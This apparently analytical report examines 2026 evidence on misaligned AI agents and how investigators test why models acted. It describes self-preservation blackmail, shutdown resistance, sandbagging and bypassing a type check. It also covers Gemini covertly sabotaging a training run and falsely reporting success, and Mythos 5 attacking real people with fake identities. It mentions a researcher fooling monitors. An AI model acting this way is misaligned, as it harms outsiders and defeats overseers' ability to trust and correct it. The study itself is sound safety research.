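The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if it adds at least a 1 in a million probability of core damage, and as a significant precursor if it adds at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt and the vessel held, but analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Analysts using this method account for the safeguards that remained, but they don't treat the good outcome as proof that the plant was safe.

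AI has nothing equivalent yet. Engineers know roughly how often a generator fails to start because they have run many tests. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a monitor misses a model that is trying to get past it, and developers replace the models every few months. AI also lacks an agreed endpoint like core damage. To score the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst would first have to say which disaster it nearly led to, and people who agree on the facts would give different answers. Nuclear operators must report certain events to the regulator, whereas much of what the public knows about AI incidents is what companies chose to publish.

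Even with better data, multiplying separate failure rates could make a disaster look far less likely than it is. Unlike a failed generator, which does not look for weaknesses in the cooling pump, an AI agent that gets past one safeguard may search for a way past the next.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* may be the closest thing AI has to a precursor list. METR compiled it for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report and still updates it. It describes 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The grades depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from ordinary limits on a task to an active investigation by people. This is similar to asking how many safeguards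 were left in a nuclear incident, but the result is a rank rather than a probability.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

The catalogue is good evidence that agents sometimes knowingly act against their users' wishes. Anyone who thought this never happened outside tests designed to provoke it should change their mind, because METR left such tests out. But the catalogue can't show how often it happens, because of how METR collected the cases:

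- 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
- 24 came from public documents, and 21 of these from Anthropic's reports on its own models. The other three came from an OpenAI blog post.
- Two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

The numbers are at least as consistent with Anthropic publishing more detail about bad behaviour than its competitors as with its models being the worst behaved. A company that published nothing would have contributed no public cases.

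The finding that no agent erased its traces should also be treated with care, because a successful cover-up would not appear in a catalogue of incidents that people noticed. METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves. Better evidence comes from a separate exercise, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion is still a judgment, but it does not rely on a sample of agents that were caught.

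### Anthropic's risk rating and METR's review

Anthropic has published several overall assessments of the risk from misalignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with a similar rating for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

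Weeks without an incident are also evidence that a model is harmless, though usually weak evidence. Suppose a harmful model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in that time and a harmless one had a 2% chance. The chance of no incident is then 70% for the harmful model and 98% for the harmless one, so seeing none lowers a 5% prior probability that the model is harmful to about 3.6%. If a harmful model would wait before acting, as in the mutiny comparison, the quiet weeks should hardly change the estimate.

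In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It is hard to tell how large this change was. If "very low" meant 1 in 1,000 and "low" meant 1 in 100, Anthropic's estimate of the odds would have risen about tenfold. If its estimates were close together on either side of the boundary between the ratings, its view might hardly have changed. A rating can also stay the same when the estimated risk changes. For one model, Anthropic had called the risk very low but higher than before, after seeing a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

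The new rating also doesn't show how much the summer's break-ins changed Anthropic's mind, because the report covers only the period up to 15 July, about a week before the company began the search that uncovered them. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known kinds of misalignment could be, but had not revealed a new kind. It also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. If a model can pass those checks and still behave this badly, then a pass is weaker evidence of safety for every other model that took them.

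Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR raised a similar concern in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would give a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the result should barely change anyone's belief.

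The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these pointed towards more risk, because they made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

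The reviewers accepted the low rating mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training good behaviour. This reason will weaken as models improve, and METR had already predicted in June that agents would soon get substantially better at setting up unauthorised operations that are hard to shut down. An incident that reveals a new ability should therefore raise the risk rating, even if it provides almost no evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

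## How investigators test why a model acted

To learn what a model is inclined to do, investigators usually have to find out why it acted as it did. Researchers call this follow-up work "model forensics". Investigators can use it to show that the model made a mistake, or to build a case that it was misaligned.

*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, describes a two-step method. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about why it acted, then test each one by changing the model's surroundings and running the task again. The researchers practised on six settings in which AI agents did something concerning. They looked for several independent experiments that supported the same explanation, because nobody can directly check a model's real reason for an act.

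### From the record to a prediction

To rerun an incident, investigators need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, the agent may have used live websites that have since changed. A language model can simulate the original sites by generating plausible replies, but the agent may notice something odd about them. Some incidents can't be repeated on the original systems. For example, nobody will let agents back into Hugging Face's live systems to see whether they would attack again, so investigators have to use a copy that may differ in ways that matter.

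Investigating why a model acted is harder for people outside the company that developed it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) divides an investigation into collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting evidence, and describes how each task changes as access to the model narrows. Researchers have done little work on how to preserve evidence when investigators can only send a model prompts and read its replies, even though the developer may replace the model at any time. They have also done little work on how to document who handled the evidence as it passed between organisations.

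Once they have the record, investigators read the chain of thought, partly to find explanations they would not have thought of themselves. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake, defamatory claims about the company and made up other results instead. The model seemed to be lying to protect the company, but Anthropic found that it had taken the strange results for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack a model. It had been trained to ignore such text.

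Investigators then need to draw from each hypothesis a prediction that doesn't follow from the others. In the invented payroll example, the agent stopped a logging program. If it mistook the program for a leftover, a clear label explaining what the program does should keep the agent from stopping it again. If the agent wanted to hide a forbidden shortcut, the label should make little difference, but the agent should leave the program running when there is no shortcut to take.

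### Changing one detail at a time

A counterfactual rerun replays an incident with one detail changed to see whether the behaviour changes. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson used this method on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to improve a fundraising email that was about to go to investors in support of a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to watch and target whole populations. In 65% of runs, the model added its concerns to the email.

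Aditya and Gerson first replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and the rate of the behaviour fell to zero, so the material had clearly triggered it. They then removed possible reasons one by one. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own but lowered the rate once they had removed other reasons. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have wrongly concluded that the country was irrelevant.

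How often the model disclosed the problem also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model motivated only by ethics would presumably tell a regulator at least as readily as a board, so the recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have affected the decision. The model's own explanations would not have settled why it acted, because it gave many reasons at once and ethics was not the most frequent, even though removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

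These results are harder to interpret when an edit changes more than one thing. For example, deleting the ethical passages from a legal review also makes the review shorter and may make the legal risk look smaller, so an investigator can't be sure which change the model responded to.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated much of the procedure in *Would This Change Your Answer*. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. For example, if it suspects that misleading parameter names caused a coding error, it can rename the parameters and check whether the error still occurs. Samples of 30 can reveal only large effects. If a behaviour's true rate is 50%, about 95% of samples will show a rate between one-third and two-thirds, so a real change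 of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether investigators could learn more by looking inside the model. They gave an AI predictor tools for reading the model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text, and asked it to judge whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and such tools may be more useful for studying sophisticated deception. Developers often cite such readings when they assess new models, but for now the readings are only suggestive evidence about causes.

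### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The most instructive case in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concerns another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The user asked it to add an automatic check for type errors, a common kind of coding fault, to a software library and then commit (save) one small file. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

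Kimi's chain of thought suggested that it might be avoiding work. It often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers first wanted to know whether Kimi was really avoiding work or had misunderstood the task and, if it was avoiding work, whether it realised that the user would disapprove.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
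|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding work. | It uses fewer workarounds as the number of errors falls. | The rate fell smoothly. |
| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone. | Asked about the same situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them. | It never did. |
| Kimi knew the user would disapprove. | When it has cheated, it more often picks a narrow review that would miss the workaround. | It did not. |

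The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong, because the third test relies on an absence of evidence. Kimi may have suspected a test, failed to understand that a narrow review would hide the workaround, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up. Repeating the test would not rule out any of these explanations, so investigators would need a different one.

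The third-person answers are also hard to interpret. They count against a simple misunderstanding, but they show only that Kimi could recognise the right course when someone else was doing the work. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* describes a similar discrepancy in another experiment, in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when questioned during the task, but never when asked about the same act in the third person. Perhaps the model recognises the rule but rationalises breaking it when the rule is inconvenient. People do this too, and it does not fit neatly into either "mistake" or "misalignment".

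A conclusion about why one model acted may not apply to another. *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

### Alarming acts with ordinary explanations

Kimi's case is not unusual. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out, on closer examination, to have a benign explanation. The cases vary in how reassuring they are.

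In a well-known kind of experiment, a model facing deletion blackmails a human to prevent it, which looks like self-preservation. Hopman and colleagues removed one prompt instruction that told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% of runs. Macar and colleagues separately found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed. The 86% rate is therefore stronger evidence of the prompt's influence than of a drive to survive. But the model still blackmailed in nearly one run in five without the instruction, which had not told it to blackmail anyone.

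In one case of apparent resistance to shutdown, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared. This is good evidence that the models had no strong drive to stay on, but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the clarification also made the order firmer, and a model with a slight preference for staying on might still obey a firm order.

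In a third case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve maths problems in general. Instead, it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attributed the behaviour to poor judgement rather than reward hacking. They may be right, but a model that has to report on its own cheating might also stop because it expects someone to read the report.

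Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, has caused more disagreement. In these experiments, models read documentation stating that developers would not deploy a model that scored too well at arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 often took this as an instruction to score badly. Aditya and Gerson found that clearing up the ambiguity stopped the sandbagging in both R1 and OpenAI's o3, and they initially concluded that confusion explained nearly all of it.

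A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that, in that study, the model sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the score had other consequences. The researcher argued that a model that was merely confused about its instructions should have been confused in those cases too, and that investigators can almost always find some edit that makes bad behaviour disappear. The investigators replied that their edits removed specific sources of confusion without telling the model to do well, and that they had designed the edits for R1 and then applied them to o3 unchanged. They stood by their conclusion about R1 but conceded that the case for o3 was far from conclusive.

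An edit that stops the behaviour shows that the edited detail was necessary in that setting, but not that the model's motive was innocent. A model with a bad motive might also act on it only when that detail is present. To rule out scheming, investigators need an edit that would change a confused model's behaviour but not a scheming model's, and such edits are hard to find.

### Lessons from the ape-language experiments

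Some critics think much of the research on misbehaving models is not rigorous enough to support claims about motives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers reported that a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people thought she had invented a word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what the teacher had just signed.

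Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers studying scheming attributed human traits to models too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges two related criticisms: researchers find concerning behaviour by searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use is unclear, and the behaviour is often compatible with a benign explanation. The institute responds by systematically varying the model's environment and measuring how the behaviour changes.

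The criticism is strongest against a single shocking transcript with no comparison. The email experiment avoids most of it because it had a control (the mundane document) and measured how often the behaviour occurred under each condition. Better test design also helps. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* draws on more than 20 test settings and recommends ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion from the start. A good setting also gives the model a legitimate way to finish the task, because a bad choice reveals little if the model had no acceptable option.

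Even after a careful experiment, investigators still have to decide how to describe the result in human terms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. On this view, calling Kimi lazy means only that it takes more shortcuts as the work grows. That use of "motive" seems reasonable, but it makes "did the model know?" harder to answer. One part of a network might produce an act while another part represents it as wrong, and it is unclear whether such a model "knew" the act was wrong.

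Poor evidence also does harm later, because people who have seen several dramatic claims about AI discredited will be slower to believe a true one.

### A case of sabotage, and what 20 runs can show

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case that is harder to explain as a mistake. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional AI project whose team planned to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The project's messages showed that Gemini had objected and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It planted a file that made the training run change nothing, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the switch only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

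In this transcript, Gemini knew what the team had decided, acted against it and hid what it had done. Investigators looked for this kind of evidence in Kimi's case and did not find it.

To measure how common the behaviour was, Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had another AI model classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, and did so covertly in 11. The other 11 models produced one covert case in 220 runs, although many of them interfered openly. With only 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55% rate of covert interference has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%. The comparison between models is even less certain, because the researchers had refined the scenario by testing it on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

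Knowing which conditions bring out the behaviour also helps. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and prompts telling it not to cheat had little effect. When it played against a human, nearly all the cheating stopped. Cheating a human opponent just as readily would have been more worrying.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have suspected that the sabotage scenario was a test, and it said so in 12 of the 20 runs. Covert sabotage occurred in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, that difference is far too small to show whether suspecting a test affected the model's behavior. A model may also suspect a test without saying so.

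Simulation awareness, a model's stated belief that its situation is a test or isn't real, doesn't always distort the result. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it voiced this suspicion. Aditya and Gerson think the greater danger is a model that also works out what the test measures, since it can then behave well to pass. But Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misdeed a test was designed to detect and then deliberately committed it. Gemini could therefore have committed sabotage partly because it thought the test was designed to detect it, though investigators can't establish this from the transcript alone.

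### When a benign cause still does harm

Even if investigators proved that Gemini was only playing along with what it took for a test, it would be unwise to give it control of a training run, because a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation can do damage. Several of the ten benign explanations likewise describe behavior that is dangerous without being malicious. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because it gave more weight to completing the user's task than to the risks. Such actions could cause a company to lose its data.

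In July, Anthropic described its own models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, relying on the models' written statements that their targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its fuller investigation found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, but Anthropic still judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned.

A benign explanation mainly helps in choosing a remedy. It is reassuring about the model's safety only if it implies that the model would have held back in other circumstances. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about claims that a model "viewed" a forbidden step as legitimate. Such a claim implies that the model would not have taken the step if it had viewed it as illegitimate. Investigators should check this with a rerun where they can.

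It also matters how often the triggering condition occurs in ordinary use. Few companies would tell an agent to consider what its situation means for its own goals, so the drop in blackmail from 86% to 18% is somewhat reassuring. Conflicting instructions are far more common. An operator who has to stop an agent quickly may not have time to explain which instruction takes priority.

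## Did the models believe their targets were simulated?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and companies while describing them in their chains of thought as part of an exercise. If the agents sincerely believed this, the attacks were mistakes, and better-labelled tests would prevent most of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic investigated this explanation, mainly for Claude Mythos 5. Both concluded that the model's claims about its targets did not follow from the evidence it had.

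### False identities on a real project

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which seven models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used accounts in their names to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused accounts it had left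 behind, so the ten runs are not independent evidence.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

In August, AISI could not say how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not tell them to leave strangers alone. An error in some task prompts also led agents to think that no solution existed within the rules, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

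### Editing the model's notes

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came out on 23 October and appeared as a preprint in November. Anthropic also published its own assessment of the incident on 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

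A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks it periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced wording that presented real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. For example, they added that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the model had found the account only through a coincidence of keywords, and that the attack would affect real people.

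The researchers used each edited summary in two experiments. In one, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns while another AI system made up the replies from websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. In the other, they asked the model directly about the maintainer, for example whether the attack would harm a real person. If confusion had caused the attacks, they should have stopped once the model answered these questions correctly.

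After about four clarifications about the target, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still went ahead in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared the attack. A direct prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

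One weakness of this experiment is that the edited summary still contained the model's ranked attack plan. Mythos 5 was reading contradictory notes that appeared to be its own, and it may have given the plan more weight. The researchers also point out that limits on a task usually come from the user or developer rather than from a summary.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A question that mentions harm may make a model more cautious, in which case its answer is a poor guide to what it had in mind while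 it worked.

In many runs, the models do not seem to have considered whether their targets were simulated. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. In 90% of its responses, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI or a planted character, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on one. This argument assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack. Occasionally, it treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of a high-quality fake.

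Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid justifications. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain the difference. All 15 justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the aim of completing the task.

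Every error favoured simulation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so any faulty argument that led to a wrong answer had to be for simulation. A model that was merely confused would show the same pattern.

A second result is harder to explain as simple confusion. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated. But when an AI grader reviewed what the model had learned along the way, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in only one.

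### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
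| Mythos 5 | 60% | It raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but 45% of its answers identified one when asked. |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. |
| Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5. |
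| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5. |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5. |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or scope. |

A model may attack more often if it believes that nothing is real, and less often if it suspects an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra doubted that its surroundings were real so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the original incident. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test so often that it is hard to tell whether they are safer or only better at recognising such tests.

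XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. In September, Anthropic suggested that better training explained the improvement. It compared Mythos 5 with a version that received more training on respecting boundaries. The extra training lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. This suggests that training helps, but the comparison also used simulated scenarios, so it can't rule out that the model had become more aware of being tested.

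Anthropic's imitation of the incidents gave much higher rates for the newer models than the other study did. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted more kinds of act, such as faking an identity, and used an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worst in both studies, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often any of these models would attack a real person.

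AISI's researchers also acknowledge that they studied only hacking exercises, relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, and had little information about how the developers had trained the models.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic had initially defended the models more strongly. On 30 July, it described its three break-ins as closer to operational failures and argued that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulations because it had falsely told them in its prompts that they had no internet access.

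The most worrying of the three incidents already fitted this account badly. Mythos 5 wanted to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. It reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, which was the actual year. The model spent hundreds of steps trying to get an account and even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed the package. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter that company's live database.

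By 31 August, Anthropic was calling motivated reasoning and recklessness alignment failures, but still held that the test's design had contributed. In September, after its own experiments, Anthropic concluded that the failures were "biased reasoning" and recklessness, and admitted it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

AISI's incident also weakens the July explanation. AISI's system prompt made no false claim about internet access, yet the same model mistook real people for characters in the exercise.

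### How Mythos 5 handled signs of reality

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell that the evidence came from real systems. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the PyPI run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

That comparison exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was only commenting as it worked. The original's prompt had also told it that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt signs of a real network, at least at first. But that doubt should have faded as the signs accumulated. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet, would multiply the odds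 of reality by 1,024, making it about ten times as likely as a simulation. The actual signs were not independent, because anyone building a convincing fake internet would fake many of them together. Even so, Mythos 5 should have become less sure over time that it was in a simulation, but it became more sure.

Anthropic also interrupted the run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 steps later, it did so in about 15%.

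Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief affected what the model did. It returned to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the plan and added signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about the same rate as before. In one run, it wrote that the registry looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and added, "proceeding regardless". The model gave up that route in every run only when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

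This seems to conflict with AISI's result, in which plain statements about real people failed to stop the attack. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted its statement into the last thing the model read, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary that the model read before up to 50 turns of work. In another Anthropic experiment that fits this explanation, a reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when three turns separated them. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It may therefore persist partly because it tends to continue whatever it is already doing, which requires no belief about simulations.

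### Other models, other explanations

Claude Opus 4.7 usually knew that the company it attacked was real. When asked whether the company really existed, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established made no difference. When Anthropic added a notice that access was forbidden, the share of runs in which the model touched the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of those remaining runs it only read data. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

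Opus 4.7's false belief that it had permission therefore seems to have influenced its actions, whereas Mythos 5's doubts about the simulation had little effect. The test is weakened because a notice forbidding access is an order as well as information. Opus 4.7 was also careless. Every time Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted that it had none.

An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to a real network, compared with 31% in the original run. Anthropic later replayed the run, telling the model it could quit without penalty if its environment had failed. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of losing its assigned target. At least in this case, the model's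 drive to finish was weak enough that permission to quit would have prevented the attack.

The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, did not depend on a belief that the targets were simulated either. The model tried to abandon its impossible task, failed because of an error in the test software, and tried to quit seven more times. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it assumed that nearly everything it could reach was part of the exercise. Mistaken belief in a simulation is therefore a poor general explanation for the summer's attacks, even if the models' statements about their beliefs are accurate.

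### Motivated reasoning or confusion?

People engage in motivated reasoning when wanting a conclusion to be true affects how they weigh the evidence. A model may not want anything in the human sense, but researchers can still test whether its conclusion depends not only on the evidence but also on whether that conclusion lets it continue its task.

The experiments rule out the simplest form of confusion, in which Mythos 5 could not tell real systems from fake ones, but they may not rule out a subtler form. Anthropic suggests that training largely in simulated environments may have made models inclined to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. This habit would produce many of the same bad arguments without any influence from the goal.

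An experiment that reversed the incentive would help distinguish a habit of assuming simulations from motivated reasoning. Suppose a model could finish its task only if a website were real. A model acting from habit would still tend to call the site fake, while one engaged in motivated reasoning would start finding reasons to think it was real. In the July incidents and most of the reruns, the habit and the incentive would have led to the same answer.

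Some of the evidence points to motivated reasoning rather than sincere confusion. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, up from 13%. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. A sincerely confused model would have little reason to change its estimate of harm just because it was asked why it was continuing.

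Evidence from inside the model is weaker. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, before the company knew of these incidents, it reported signs that the model was aware its reckless acts were transgressive. In September, Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words and found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%. These signs are ambiguous because a description such as "building a justification for continuing" could refer only to the text the model was writing.

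The origin of the bias is also unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Anthropic found mild versions of such reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on. This is some evidence against the idea. Anthropic does think it was wrong to leave out some exercises that taught the model to accept failure. It had worried that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees had found the version trained without them much more usable.

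Recklessness is easier to establish than motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 went ahead while admitting that its target might be real, which was wrong even if it was unsure, just as it is wrong to fire a gun that is only probably unloaded. It is unclear whether the model knew in July that its targets were real, so the incidents do not clearly meet the narrow definition of misalignment. The case for knowing misconduct is stronger in AISI's reruns, where the summary plainly stated that the targets were real and out of scope.

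### When the reasoning misleads a monitor

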